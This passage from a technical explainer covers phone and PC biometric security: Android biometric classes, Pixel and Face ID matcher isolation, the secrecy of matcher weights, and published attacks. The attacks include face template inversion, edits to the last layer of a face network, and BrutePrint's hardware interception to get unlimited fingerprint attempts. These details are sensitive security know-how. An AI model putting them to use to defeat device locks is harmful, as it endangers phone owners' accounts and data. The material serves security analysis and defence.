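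The trusted application writes an authentication token. It contains the time of the match and a 64-bit number that identifies the user, which the phone generated at random when the owner first set a PIN, pattern or password. The trusted application then computes a tag:

tag = HMAC(K, contents of the token)

HMAC is a standard method of computing a tag from a message and a secret key, K. As with the tags on the Secure Enclave's memory, nobody can forge one without the key. The token then travels as follows:

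1. The trusted application hands the token and tag to Android's Keystore service.
2. The Keystore service attaches them to the app's request to use a key.
3. KeyMint computes the tag again with its own copy of K and compares the two.
4. If they agree, KeyMint checks the time of the match and decides whether to allow the use of the key.

An attacker who controls Android can delay or discard the token, but cannot change the user number or the time without making the tag invalid. The token is therefore more useful than a simple "yes", which a compromised Android could forge.

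All of this depends on K staying inside the TEE. Programs in the same TEE can share K directly if the TEE allows that. Otherwise, they derive it together at startup from a secret they already share, with Android relaying the messages. In Trusty, Google's own TEE operating system, only KeyMint stores K, and the fingerprint program requests it each time it needs it.

Google requires a new random K at every startup to stop attackers from reusing old tokens. The clock that stamps the tokens generally counts from the latest startup, so times repeat. Suppose a key is available for five minutes after a match, and an attacker saves a token stamped ten minutes after startup. The attacker restarts the phone, waits ten minutes and presents the token. KeyMint rejects it because its tag was made with the old K. If K had stayed the same, the tag would be valid and the match would seem to have just happened.

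Changing K doesn't prevent reuse before the next restart. If an app's key stays available for five minutes after a match, malicious software that controls Android can use it during that time too. Android therefore also offers keys that need a separate match for each use. The fingerprint interface gives each such operation an ID, and a token for one operation can't be used for another.

Each set of enrolled fingers or faces also has an identifier, which changes when somebody adds to the set. An app can tie its key to this identifier. If a bank's app does this, a thief who has learned the owner's PIN can add a finger and unlock the phone with it, but can't use that finger to release the bank's key.

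### From one fingerprint rule to three classes

In 2015, the compatibility rules for Android 6.0 required phones to match fingerprints in a trusted execution environment (TEE) or on a chip with a secure channel to the TEE. Google has since extended the rules to faces and other biometrics. Android 9 added the spoof acceptance rate, with a limit of 7 percent for fingerprints, and Android 10 added a new system for secure face matching.

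Google now sorts biometrics into three classes by how well they perform and how well the phone protects them, whichever part of the body they use. The current limits are in section 7.3.10 of the Android Open Source Project's compatibility definition for Android 17. All three classes may unlock the phone, according to the project's *Biometrics*.

| | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
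| False accept rate | Below 1 in 50,000 | Below 1 in 50,000 | Below 1 in 50,000 |
| False reject rate (recommended) | Below 10% | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| Spoof acceptance, overall | Up to 30% | Up to 20% | Up to 7% |
| Spoof acceptance, Level A fakes | Up to 30% | Up to 20% | Up to 7% |
| Spoof acceptance, Level B fakes | Up to 40% | Up to 30% | Up to 20% |
| Isolated matching and secure pipeline | Optional | Required | Required |
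| Longest time before the phone asks for the PIN, pattern or password | 24 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
| Can confirm the user to apps | No | Yes | Yes |
| Can release apps' keys | No | No | Yes |

In biometric testing, Level A fakes usually take little time or skill to make, and Level B fakes take more. The spoof figures also cover impostors, who imitate the owner without a physical fake.

All three classes have the same limit on false accepts, so a random stranger is no more likely to unlock a Class 1 phone than a Class 3 phone that only just meets the limit. The classes differ in how well they resist a deliberate attacker, whether by presenting a fake face or fingerprint or by taking over the kernel.

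The 7 percent limit for Class 3 is also less strict than it looks, because it is an overall rate. Google lets any single type of fake succeed up to 40 percent of the time, and only recommends that Class 3 systems keep each type to 7 percent. An attacker who knew which fake worked best on a particular phone would use that one. At 40 percent, at least one of five independent tries would succeed about 92 percent of the time.

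Google requires a phone with Class 3 biometrics to ask for the PIN, pattern or password after at most twenty failed matches, compared with five on an iPhone. It also recommends a pause of at least 30 seconds after the first five. At the permitted error rate, twenty tries would give a random stranger at most a 1 in 2,500 chance of being accepted. In Classes 1 and 2, the phone must ask after three failures.

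For Classes 2 and 3, the match may run in a TEE, on a chip with a secure channel to the isolated environment, or in a protected virtual machine. A protected virtual machine is a separate software environment on the main processor. A hypervisor, a program that runs beneath the operating system and controls access to memory, keeps Android out of it. In all three cases, Google forbids manufacturers from exposing unencrypted biometric data to the ordinary side, and the rule explicitly covers embeddings.

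Class 1 has no such requirement. A phone maker can run a Class 1 matcher as an ordinary Android program, so face unlock alone doesn't show that a phone isolates the match. Class 1 permits face unlock to open only the lock screen. Maring (2026), in *My favorite Pixel 11 Pro feature is something no other Android phone*, reports this limit on Samsung and Motorola phones.

### How testers measure a fake's chances

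Android's testing guide describes how testers measure the spoof figures. To test face unlock, a tester photographs the enrolled person, cuts out the printed face and bends it at the cheeks to suggest depth. The tester's eyes show through holes in the print, in case the phone checks for blinking. The tester then moves the fake around the phone in steps of 10 degrees to find the angle where it works best, and measures the success rate at that angle. The guide also covers videos and 3D-printed masks. For fingerprints, testers lift a print from a surface the person has touched and cast it in materials such as gelatine, wood glue or latex paint.

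A test needs at least ten enrolled people. Google recommends a margin of error of 5 percentage points, which requires 385 attempts per person, or about 32 hours for ten people at 30 seconds per attempt. With that margin, a measured rate of 7 percent is compatible with a true rate between 2 and 12 percent, so a phone that just qualifies for Class 3 may have a true rate above the limit.

Google's method also tests only copies of the owner's face or finger, not patterns that might fool the matcher without resembling the owner. The guide describes such attacks on depth-based face systems as plausible but not yet shown to work.

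### Why cameras are harder to isolate

A fingerprint sensor is used only to read fingerprints, so a device maker can give the TEE sole access to it. The front camera is also used for selfies and video calls, and its pictures normally go into memory that Android controls. An attacker who controls the kernel could therefore try the same attack as with Face ID and give the matcher an old picture of the owner.

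A secure camera path prevents this by limiting what can write to the memory that holds the picture. In the Android Open Source Project's *Face authentication HIDL*, Google suggests using memory that only the camera hardware can update and, ideally, that only the TEE and the hardware can access. Google provides no reference version of the face service because the hardware differs so much between phones, so each maker has to build its own.

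For Classes 2 and 3, the Android 17 rules forbid anything outside the isolated environment from reading or altering camera frames during face enrolment or matching. If a phone uses a single ordinary colour camera, Google lets Android read the frames, for example to show the owner a preview during enrolment, but not alter them.

The exception gives up little secrecy, because malicious software with control of Android could photograph the owner with the same camera at any other time. Infrared images and depth maps are harder to get elsewhere, and the stricter rule still applies to them.

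A phone can match its owner's face while the owner is only looking at the screen, so a face match alone doesn't show consent. Android therefore requires an extra confirmation by default when an app asks for a passive biometric such as a face, though an app can waive it for sign-in. Google recommends using a physical button for this, wired so that a compromised kernel can't fake the press, much like the power button that confirms a new fingerprint keyboard on a Mac.

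### The Pixel 4's separate face chip

Google's phones have used two different designs for face unlock. The Pixel 4, released in 2019, had infrared cameras and a separate processor called the Pixel Neural Core. Android Police's *Pixel Neural Core is no more* (2020) describes powering the infrared face unlock as one of the chip's main functions.

Driver code that Google published, with copyright dates of 2018 and 2019, shows how such a system worked. The dates and the infrared images fit the Pixel 4, although the code doesn't mention that phone and uses the name "Airbrush" for the face chip.

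The driver runs in Android's kernel and communicates with a hypervisor. It supplies the memory addresses of four images, a left and right view under projected dots and another pair under even light. If the images come from the secure camera, the memory is already assigned to the face chip, which can only read it. The hypervisor can reject the request with the error "Insecure path detected". Otherwise the face chip processes the images, and the driver collects the result. The chip then wipes its working data, which usually takes about 20 milliseconds.

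The results also include a token for "Citadel", Google's code name for its Titan M security chip. So the kernel driver sets up the match and passes messages, but doesn't do the matching. The face network presumably ran on the Airbrush chip, although the driver's code mentions that chip's firmware without describing its contents.

Google seems to have added the protection during development. The driver still contains code for images from an unprotected camera. In April 2019, a clean-up of Google's face code, *misc* (Pomazau, 2019), removed what was left of a non-secure route that Google had already abandoned.

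This design needed extra cameras and an extra chip. Google dropped both the Neural Core and infrared face unlock from the Pixel 5.

### From the Pixel 7 to the Pixel 11

Face unlock returned on the Pixel 7 with an ordinary front camera. According to Biometric Update's *Pixel 8 boasts improved biometrics with Face Unlock*, the feature was rated Class 1 on the Pixel 7 and Class 3 on the Pixel 8. Pixel 8 owners could therefore approve payments and sign in to banking apps with their faces. Yet Android Central's *Why the Pixel 8's Face Unlock upgrade is a big deal* points out that the two phones have similar single front cameras.

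When Google announced the Pixel 8's Tensor G3 chip, it credited "new machine learning advancements" for the higher rating. The camera may also help, since its autofocus system can produce a depth map, according to 9to5Google. Each pixel in such a camera has two halves that capture the scene from slightly different positions, and the shift between the two views indicates distance. A flat photograph of a face has a different depth map from a real face, so a network could learn to tell them apart.

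Google's code suggests that the Pixel 7 already had some isolation, although Class 1 doesn't require any, so better isolation might not explain the change of class. Iqbal (2022), in *Give gralloc access to the faceauth_heap_device*, let Android's graphics memory allocator use a dedicated area of memory that face authentication required. Evolution X's *Camera*, a copy of a Google code change kept by an independent Android project, explains that the face authentication code in the camera software needs access to the TEE. The change is labeled gs201, the code name of the Pixel 7's chip.

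If the finished Pixel 7 used this code, its face unlock already involved the TEE. In that case, the Pixel 8 probably improved mostly at resisting fakes, which agrees with Google's explanation. This evidence isn't conclusive, because a phone can use a TEE for part of face unlock without securing the whole process, and the Pixel 8 may have fixed a weakness that nobody outside Google knows about. Chung (2023), in *Camera*, gave the camera software the same kind of TEE access on "P23" devices, presumably the Pixel 8 family.

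Google doesn't say where the Pixel 8's face network runs. Maring, a journalist, reports that Google tuned its face models to the TPU, the machine-learning accelerator on its Tensor chips. Google's memory-management code provides some further evidence. A public copy hosted by Linaro, which develops open-source software for Arm chips, lists separate areas of memory named "faceauth_tpu-secure", "famodel-secure" and "faimg-secure". In the same code change, Google added an area for evaluating face authentication. Google marked this area as protected and open to the camera hardware, and noted that it is mostly for debugging.

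The names suggest that the TPU runs the face network, with the model and the images in protected memory. If so, Google's design resembles the one Apple has used since the A14, in which the Secure Enclave shares an accelerator with apps. But the names don't show how the TPU switches between apps and face matching, whether it clears its state in between, or which Pixels use all of these areas. Apple documents the switching and clearing for its own chips, at least in outline.

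Outsiders may learn less from newer code. Evolution X's *Consolidate SELinux for faceauth_rawimage* copies a Google change that moved part of the face authentication settings from a chip-specific folder to one labelled "proprietary".

The Pixel 11, which Google launched in August 2026, has a new Tensor G6 processor and a Titan M3 security chip. Siddiqui (2026), in *Google announces Tensor G6, bringing 4K Portrait Video and more*, writes that Google shared few details about the processor, as usual. Maring considers the underlying face unlock technology unchanged since the Pixel 8. The Italian article *Pixel 11 migliora il Face Unlock negli ambienti più bui* (2026) reports that the phone recognizes faces faster and more accurately in poor light than the Pixel 10 does. Maring and the Italian article can both be right if Google improved the model or the camera and kept the basic design.

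An ordinary camera's main weakness is that it works poorly in low light, which infrared would fix. According to a leak reported in Biometric Update's *Google face unlock upgrade may miss Pixel 11 launch*, Google was developing an infrared system called Project Toscana, but it wasn't ready for the Pixel 11.

Maring argues that other Android brands lack a comparable face unlock because they would have to adapt their own models to chips they don't design. That may be the commercial reason, but Google's rules don't require a Google chip, and any maker whose system meets the Class 3 limits may use it for payments. *Apple just gave iPhone Duo face unlock* (Davies, 2026) describes a face unlock on Apple's iPhone Duo that uses ordinary cameras and can do less than the Pixel's.

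### Matching on the sensor chip

A fingerprint sensor can also do the matching itself. Android's rules have allowed this since 2015. Microsoft's *Windows Hello Enhanced Sign-in Security*, a guide to the stronger of Windows' two protections for biometric sign-in, describes the design most clearly. Under that protection, Microsoft accepts only fingerprint sensors that do their own matching.

Such a sensor has its own small processor and memory. It scans the finger, compares the scan with templates stored on the chip, and reports the result. Neither the scan nor the template has to leave the chip, so an attacker who takes over the computer's main processor can't steal the fingerprint from there.

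The computer still has to verify that the answer comes from a genuine sensor, because an attacker could otherwise connect a device that always reported a match. During manufacture, the sensor maker embeds a certificate issued by Microsoft in the sensor. An isolated part of Windows checks the certificate and sets up a secure session with the sensor to protect match results and enrolment commands. On an Android phone, the secure channel to the TEE serves the same purpose, and a program in the TEE would presumably turn the sensor's answer into an authentication token.

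This arrangement works because a fingerprint matcher can be very small. The network that Innovatrics ran on a 100 MHz smart-card processor would suit the sensor's processor. However, the sensor maker's firmware becomes part of the trusted code, and a matcher too large for the sensor's processor has to run elsewhere. Microsoft doesn't use this method for faces.

### Face matching on Windows

For faces, Enhanced Sign-in Security runs the matcher on the computer's main processor and uses a hypervisor to isolate it. The hypervisor sets aside memory that only protected processes can read, and lets the infrared camera write directly into it. The protected matcher creates the face template there and, before storing it on disk, encrypts it with keys that the rest of Windows can't reach. After a match, protected Windows software authorises the use of the sign-in keys over a secure channel to the Trusted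 Platform Module, a security component that guards them. This design is similar to Android's option of a protected virtual machine. Unlike Apple's, it needs no separate security processor for the match, but the hypervisor and the protected Windows software must be free of exploitable faults.

The protection also depends on the computer and its settings. The camera, chipset and firmware must support it, and Microsoft excludes external cameras. Copilot+ PCs, Microsoft's category of computers built for AI features, have it on by default, although some lack a built-in sensor that works with it. Users can switch it off to sign in with an incompatible camera or fingerprint reader. Windows then runs the biometric software for that device in an ordinary system process.

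## Does the secure hardware keep the matching network secret?

Isolated hardware should hide a matcher's weights from the ordinary operating system while the matcher is running. However, neither Apple nor Google promises in its biometrics documentation to keep those weights confidential, although both make detailed promises about templates and match decisions.

### What the vendors promise

| | Apple | Google, for Android Classes 2 and 3 |
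|---|---|---|
| Template | Encrypted, available only to the Secure Enclave, never leaves the device | Encrypted, unreadable outside the isolated environment, unusable on another phone |
| Match decision | Made inside the Secure Enclave from signed images | An attacker who controls the kernel must not be able to inject data that passes as the user |
| Weights | No promise | No rule |

According to Apple's customer page *Face ID & Privacy*, a key available only to the Secure Enclave protects Face ID data. In its security guide, Apple lists the saved data this covers as the embeddings from enrolment and from some later unlocks. The list doesn't include the matching network's weights. Apple also describes the Secure Enclave as a way to protect "sensitive user data", and the weights belong to Apple, not to the user.

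Google's wording is broader, but its rules are about the people who enrol, not the matching network. Android's rules protect "identifiable biometric data or any data derived from it (such as embeddings)". Read very literally, this could include the network's weights, which developers derive from pictures of faces. But another rule in the same section requires the phone to delete all of a user's identifiable biometric data when the user's account is removed. If that included the matching network, the phone could never recognise anyone again.

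The weights may be protected even without a promise that they are. Google's code for its Pixel phones names a protected area of memory that seems to hold the face model. Securing's *From .mlmodel to encrypted .mlmodelc*, an article from a security consultancy, explains that app developers can encrypt the models they deliver to Core ML, Apple's system for running models in apps. Someone can extract an unencrypted model from an app and, with some reverse engineering, use it in another one. Apple therefore knows that companies may want to hide their weights, but it says nothing about protecting its own.

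### What Wu found on the iPhone XR

The main public evidence about Apple's own weights is Wu's study of the iPhone XR, presented at the security conference Black Hat Asia in May 2021. The decryption key for that phone's Secure Enclave firmware had been public for more than a year, and Wu wondered why nobody had disclosed the Face ID network.

An encrypted file on the ordinary system partition, the part of storage that holds iOS, appeared to contain the weights. A program in the Secure Enclave checked the file against a hash, a short code calculated from the file's contents, which changes if anyone alters the file. Apple had fixed the expected hash in the firmware. The program then decrypted the file with a key also in the firmware and passed the result to the program that drives the accelerator.

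Wu wasn't certain what the file contained. He headed the relevant slide "FaceID weights(?)", although the talk's abstract is less tentative and refers to the parameters of the Face ID neural network. There is good circumstantial evidence that the file holds those parameters. Its folder has the same internal name, Pearl, as the kernel driver that relays Face ID requests, and the program that receives the file contains the code that runs Face ID on the accelerator. But Wu's slides don't include a test in which the decrypted numbers worked as a face network.

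If Wu was right, the secrecy of the weights depended entirely on the secrecy of the firmware, because once outsiders could read the firmware, they also had the key to the weights.

Apple could have protected the file more strongly by using the Secure Enclave's encryption circuit, which can use keys built into the chip. According to Apple, software can ask this circuit to decrypt something, but no software, not even sepOS, can extract the key. With that protection, reading the firmware would not have revealed the key. An attacker would have needed to run code inside the Secure Enclave or break the chip's hardware. Apple's choice suggests that it saw the secrecy of these weights as useful but not critical, though it may have had other reasons.

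The network's structure was harder to recover. A file of weights is a long list of numbers that doesn't by itself determine what the network computes. Twelve numbers could form a layer that turns three inputs into four outputs, or six inputs into two. A real network has many layers and far more numbers, so there are too many possible arrangements to try one by one.

On the XR, Wu found no readable description of the layers, only the values that the Secure Enclave wrote to the accelerator's control registers. Apple publishes no manual for these registers, and Wu could not interpret the values directly. Wu then studied the Neural Engine that apps can use, because Apple's software for it contains leftover debugging code that reveals what its registers do. Wu used this information to write a tool that lists the registers and values in a compiled app model. The same information might help to decode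 the Face ID network if the two accelerators are similar enough, but the slides do not include a reconstruction of that network.

So missing documentation, not encryption, kept the structure hidden. This kind of protection weakens as outsiders learn more about the hardware, and Bryngelson has since learned more about the M1's Neural Engine.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable study of Face ID on a newer chip. The second memory key that Apple introduced with the A14 should help protect the weights while the network is running, but we can't infer from it how Apple stores the file or where it keeps the file's key. Apple may have changed either of these since the XR.

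### A secret on one phone and a secret on every phone

An earlier leak shows why templates were much safer than weights in this design. In August 2017, shortly before Apple announced Face ID, a hacker called xerub published a decryption key for Secure Enclave firmware. NowSecure (2017), a mobile security company, confirmed that the key worked. Apple told Threatpost (2017), a security news site, that the leak would not endanger user data even if the key was genuine. The security researcher Patrick Wardle did not consider the leak "really bad", since researchers could now look for faults in code they had been unable to inspect.

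Apple's claim is plausible because the key that encrypts a template depends on a random number unique to each phone's chip, and that number isn't in the firmware. Someone who reads all the code learns how the phone encrypts templates but still can't decrypt them. An attacker therefore has to break into each phone separately to steal the templates on it.

For the weights, which phones of one model presumably share, a single success is enough. Suppose that an attack on the hardware works once in 10,000 tries, and that attackers try it on 10,000 phones. On average they steal one template, which exposes one person. If *q* is the chance of success on each phone and *N* is the number of phones, the chance of extracting the weights at least once is

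1 − (1 − q)ᴺ

which here is about 63 percent. With 50,000 phones, the attackers would on average get five templates, and their chance of getting the weights would be over 99 percent.

A maker could encrypt the weights differently for each phone. Then no single key would open every copy, and an attacker would have to break into at least one phone instead of reading firmware. This would improve on what Wu described. But every phone must still decrypt its copy to the same weights to run the network, so one successful break-in would expose the weights for all of them.

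The maker can replace leaked weights, which it can't do with a stolen template. Apple planned for new networks from the start. Help Net Security's *How Apple's Face ID works, learns, and protects* quotes the company's 2017 explanation that the iPhone X could run stored enrolment images through an updated network, so owners wouldn't have to enrol again. Apple's current guide says the phone discards those images, so the plan evidently changed. However Apple now handles the switch, a copy of the old network would be a poor guide to how a phone with a new one matches faces. Replacing the weights would help the maker of a leaked assistant model much less, because the old copy would still answer questions.

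### Why integrity matters more for a matcher

A face lock can still work if everyone can read its matching network's weights, but not if an attacker can change them. So any vendor that promises trustworthy match decisions is in effect also promising that nobody can alter the network.

The XR's firmware contained both the decryption key and the expected hash, so the leak revealed both. Anyone with the key could decrypt the weights, but knowing the hash was almost no help in replacing them. Wu identified it as SHA-384, which is 384 bits long, so an attacker trying random files would need about 2³⁸⁴ attempts, a number with 116 digits, to find one that passed. The attacker also couldn't put a different hash in the firmware, because reading the firmware doesn't make it possible to sign a new version.

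Without such a check, the simplest attack would be to install a network that produces the same embedding for every face. If it were already on the phone when the owner enrolled, every later scan would match the template and the phone would open for anyone. If the attacker installed it after enrolment, it would probably lock everyone out, since the template came from the original network. The owner might then reset Face ID and enrol again, and the phone would then open for anyone.

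The owner might notice if the lock opened for the whole family, so a subtler attacker would change the network's behaviour only for particular people. *Manipulating Weights in Face-Recognition AI Systems* (Schneier, 2023) discusses research in which the attacker does this by editing only the last layer of a face network. The edit is calculated directly, without retraining.

For example, suppose a stranger's face produces (0.6, 0, 0.8), while the owner's template is the invented one from the first section, (0.6, 0.8, 0). Their similarity is 0.36, far below the threshold of 0.90. An attacker could edit the last layer so that it replaces the second and third numbers with their average. Both faces would then produce (0.6, 0.4, 0.4), and the network could no longer tell them apart.

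Both would at first score only 0.82 against the old template. Under the invented thresholds used earlier, that is a near miss, so the phone would add a new capture to the template as soon as the owner typed the passcode. After that, the stranger would match. Removing one direction from an embedding with hundreds of numbers would barely affect most other people, so an ordinary accuracy test might not reveal the change.

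Schneier points out that nobody really understands how the weights work. An inspector couldn't spot altered weights by looking at them, but a hash check rejects any change without anyone needing to understand the network.

### What a leaked matcher would give an attacker

There is still a case for keeping the network secret, because a copy would help an attacker fool the phone. The phone shows an impostor only whether each attempt succeeded, and it requires the passcode after a few failures. A copy of the matcher on the attacker's own computer would give an exact score for every attempt, with no limit on tries. An attacker with photographs of the owner could use those scores to refine a mask or a printed pattern thousands of times before touching the phone. Android's spoof tests don't cover such patterns.

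How much this adds depends on what attackers can do without the weights. In Kim, Paik and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking High Confidence*, the attacker has only a surrogate, a different face network used in place of the target. The target system compares submitted faces with an enrolled one and returns a similarity score. For submitted face number *i*, the score is roughly

sᵢ ≈ xᵢ · y

where xᵢ is the embedding of the submitted face and y is the unknown embedding of the enrolled person. Each score is therefore a clue to y. If embeddings had only three entries, and the attacker had faces with the embeddings (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), three scores would be enough. They would come back as 0.6, 0.8 and 0, which is the owner's template. Real embeddings are longer, so 100 scores give only an estimate. A second network then turns the estimate into a picture of a face.

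The attacker calculates xᵢ with the surrogate, because the target's weights are unknown. This works because well-trained face networks tend to place the same people at similar distances from one another. The match between two networks isn't exact, though, and Kim and colleagues measured how much an earlier version of the attack lost as a result. They compared the rebuilt face with the real one under four conditions:

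| What the attacker has | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| A surrogate network | 0.33 |
| The target's own weights | 0.46 |
| The weights and an ideal way to turn embeddings into faces | 0.53 |
| All of that, and a better choice of submitted faces | 0.64 |

About 0.2 percent of the rebuilt faces passed in the first condition and more than 97 percent in the last, at a threshold meant to admit one stranger in a million. Access to the weights raised the average similarity by 0.13, and the other two changes together raised it by 0.18. Leaked weights would therefore help an attacker, but better technique can help at least as much.

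Kim and colleagues then improved the attack without using the target's weights. With 100 scores per person, they succeeded in 92.8 percent of attempts against Amazon's commercial face recognition service at a threshold of 99 out of 100, which Amazon recommends for law enforcement. Against open-source networks at the one-in-a-million threshold, the success rate was between 33 and 89 percent.

This attack would not work on a phone as it stands, because the phone returns no scores. An attacker with a leaked matcher could score a fake against a photograph of the owner, but not against the template sealed in the phone. The photograph is also an imperfect substitute for the infrared images and depth maps that Face ID uses. Even with a picture that fooled the matcher, the attacker would have to make a physical object with the right shape and get it past the separate anti-spoofing network. If that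 network leaked too, attackers could test fakes against both networks before trying the phone.

A leaked matcher would be more dangerous if the attacker also had a stolen template. Rebuilding a recognisable face from a template is called template inversion. Usually the attacker feeds many pictures to the matching network, records the embedding of each, and trains a second network to reconstruct the pictures from their embeddings. The attacker in *LBFTI* (2026), for example, has the victim's template and can submit any picture to the network, but doesn't know the network's structure or weights.

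A phone blocks this method by not releasing embeddings, but a leak of the matcher would remove that obstacle. Anyone could then run the network themselves and produce as many pairs of pictures and embeddings as they needed. A face rebuilt from one system's template may also fool other systems, and the method in *CLIP-FTI* (2025) did this more successfully than earlier attacks.

Attackers may eventually be able to reconstruct a face from a stolen template without the matching network that produced it. In *GMoE-FTI*, Shen, Xia and colleagues (2026) built a system for templates from unknown networks. They sorted published face networks into five families by how their embeddings are spread out, and trained a converter for one network from each family. A classifier estimates which family a stolen template belongs to, and the system uses that estimate to blend the five converters' results before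 generating a face.

Shen and colleagues tested the method on templates from seven networks that they had left out of the training. On average, the share of rebuilt faces that passed as the right person was 40 percent higher than with earlier methods. But by their classification, all seven networks belong to two of the five families, and the system had trained on a network from each. Apple doesn't disclose how it trained its network, which also works from infrared images and depth maps. The method might therefore fail on a Face ID template, so anyone who had stolen one would still find the actual Face ID network valuable.

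Keeping a matcher's weights secret gives a face lock a useful second line of defence. The weights alone are little help to an attacker who can't also get a template or build a convincing fake.

### The owner as ally or adversary

A thief usually has only one phone and doesn't know its passcode. Many of the phone's defences rely on these limits, such as Face ID's cap on failed matches. The Secure Enclave's storage chip also counts wrong passcodes, and on an iPhone it erases the passcode-protected data after ten. The owner helps by choosing a good passcode and installing security updates, because a stolen template would hurt them.

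A competitor who wants the weights can buy a phone in a shop, enrol a willing employee and set the passcode, so the limits on failed attempts are irrelevant. There is no hurry, nobody reports the phone as stolen, and if an experiment destroys it, the competitor can buy another. The competitor can also leave an old phone without updates once researchers have published a flaw in its software. An update that fixes the flaw protects the templates of everyone who installs it, but it doesn't protect the weights, because the old phones in the competitor's laboratory remain vulnerable and contain whatever network Apple shipped at the time.

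Some defences, such as memory encryption and signed firmware, hinder both thieves and competitors because they don't depend on who knows the passcode. Apple also keeps the chip's root keys out of reach of its debugging connections, and monitors the Secure Enclave's voltage and clock. If somebody pushes either outside the safe range, perhaps to make a security check fail, the Secure Enclave stops until the chip resets. Apple needs these measures against thieves with laboratory equipment, but they have to work without help from the person holding the phone.

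Wu did the study using Apple's software and a key that somebody else had already published, without a stolen phone or any iPhone owner's passcode or face.

Apple's face network has modest value to a phone buyer who extracts it. A competitor would avoid the cost of training its own network but would need a similar infrared camera to use Apple's. The phone's owner and its maker both lose if a template leaks, but the owner would lose nothing if an assistant model leaked, and might gain a copy to run on other machines or sell. The maker would therefore have to protect the weights from every customer, including those who own the phone, know its passcode and are free to take it apart.

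## Where have these systems been broken?

Published attacks on phone biometrics have mostly targeted the owner's fingerprints or the lock, and hardly ever the manufacturer's model weights. They still show which parts of these systems tend to fail.

### Fingerprints in an open file

The crudest failure predates Android's rules for fingerprint hardware. In *Fingerprints On Mobile Devices*, a paper for the 2015 Black Hat security conference, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported that the HTC One Max saved a picture of the owner's fingerprint in an unencrypted file that any app could read. The phone replaced the picture each time somebody used the sensor, so a malicious app running in the background could collect a print from every swipe. HTC fixed the fault after the team reported it.

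This phone had no isolation to break. Its kernel communicated directly with the sensor, and ordinary Android software handled the prints.

### The sensor and its wires

Phones that kept enrolled fingerprints in TrustZone could still leak new scans. TrustZone can reserve a sensor for the secure side, but Zhang and colleagues found that most makers had not used this feature properly. When the processor switched back to the ordinary side, software there could still access the sensor. The researchers confirmed the problem on several phones, including the HTC One Max and the Samsung Galaxy S5.

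Malicious software could exploit this only if it controlled Android's kernel or, on some phones, had a lesser system privilege that was easier to get. It could then read the owner's fingerprint each time they touched the sensor, without the attacker being near the phone. All the affected manufacturers issued patches. The team expected similar problems on laptops, where the fingerprint driver was part of the kernel.

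Giving the TEE sole access to the sensor, as Google now asks, keeps out malicious software but doesn't stop somebody who opens the phone and attaches hardware to the sensor's wires. In *BrutePrint*, Chen and He (2023) tested such an attack on six Android phones, two Huawei phones running HarmonyOS, and two iPhones. They placed a circuit board costing about 15 dollars between the sensor and the processor. On the eight non-Apple phones, the sensor sent its data unencrypted, so the board could copy or replace a scan. On the iPhone SE and iPhone 7, the board could do neither, because Touch ID encrypts the data.

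The attacker needs the phone for several hours with its back cover off, but doesn't need to control Android or know anything about the owner.

The check for fake fingers is meant to catch artificial fingers on the glass, so it gave little protection against images substituted without any finger there. On a OnePlus 7 Pro, Chen and He submitted 1,000 fingerprint pictures from a different kind of sensor, and the phone rejected every one before matching, most likely because of that check. After they used a neural network to make the pictures look like the phone's own scans, none were rejected before matching.

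### Counting the failures

Substituted images would be of little use if the phone stopped after five wrong ones. Chen and He found two ways around that limit.

A phone usually takes several pictures during one touch, so that a single smudged picture doesn't lock out the owner. If a technical error interrupts the touch, the phone cancels the attempt and doesn't count it as a failure. But by then the matcher has compared the earlier pictures, and a match would have opened the phone. An attacker who can cause such an error at the right moment can therefore make guesses that the phone doesn't count. This attack worked on all six Android phones and, to a limited extent, on the iPhones.

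The other flaw affected the Xiaomi, Vivo and Huawei phones. After too many failed attempts, they locked the user out, but the matcher kept comparing prints. The attacker could tell whether a print had matched from the matcher's behaviour, such as how many pictures it took, and could use the matching print once the lockout ended.

| Phones | Tries normally allowed at the lock screen | Tries achieved | Sensor data encrypted |
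|---|---|---|---|
| Six Android phones (Xiaomi, Vivo, OPPO, Samsung and two OnePlus) | 5 to 50 | Unlimited | No |
| Two Huawei phones | 20 | Unlimited | No |
| iPhone SE and iPhone 7 | 5 | 15 | Yes |

On Android, the matcher ran in the TEE, but an ordinary system service counted failures, and only when the TEE reported a failed match. A cancelled attempt produced no report, so it wasn't counted. The iPhones seem to have an additional counter for cancelled attempts, which Chen and He inferred from the phones' behaviour.

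With unlimited tries, the false accept rate determines how long the lock holds. If a stranger's print matches one enrolled finger with probability *p*, the owner has enrolled *r* fingers, and the board submits *s* pictures per second, the chance of a false match within *t* seconds is about

1 − (1 − rp)ˢᵗ

and the average wait is 1/(rps) seconds. At Android's limit of 1 in 50,000, with one finger and one picture per second, that is 50,000 seconds, or almost 14 hours. Chen and He estimated average times between 2.9 and 13.9 hours for six of the phones with one enrolled finger, and between 40 minutes and 2.8 hours with the maximum number enrolled. Most Android phones ask for the passcode only after 72 hours, so the attacker has enough time.

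Nobody ran those searches to the end, though. Chen and He demonstrated the process on the OnePlus 7 Pro with pictures of the enrolled finger taken on another sensor. After conversion, 71 percent of the pictures unlocked the phone. They also submitted 1,000 pictures of fingers that weren't enrolled. At a false match rate of 1 in 50,000, that many pictures would produce an average of 0.02 false matches, so the experiment couldn't confirm the estimated search times. A real search would also need a large collection of different people's fingerprints.

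Chen and He also found that apps shared one failure count with the lock screen. Someone who could already unlock the phone could reset the count by doing so, then keep guessing in a banking or privacy app. PayPal was vulnerable to this attack on all ten phones.

They recommend limiting cancelled attempts and encrypting the sensor's data, but report no fixes by the phone makers. The phones they tested ran Android 8 to 11, HarmonyOS 2 and iOS 14, so newer phones may behave differently.

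### A genuine match for the wrong purpose

A correct match can still do harm if the owner doesn't know what it approves. Zhang and colleagues described malicious software that shows a fake lock screen. When the owner touches the sensor to unlock the phone, the phone approves a money transfer in the background. They considered every fingerprint system of the time vulnerable, and by June 2015 they had seen no major vendor give the owner trustworthy confirmation of what a touch would approve. Android's newer tokens can tie a match to one operation, but they don't show the owner what that operation is.

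The team also pointed out that the list of enrolled fingers appears in the ordinary Settings app, outside the TEE. A dishonest seller could enrol an extra finger on a new phone and alter Settings to hide it. The matcher would then correctly recognise somebody the owner had never approved. The seller would need either root access (full administrative control of Android) or to replace the phone's system software.

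### A factory test left in the trusted application

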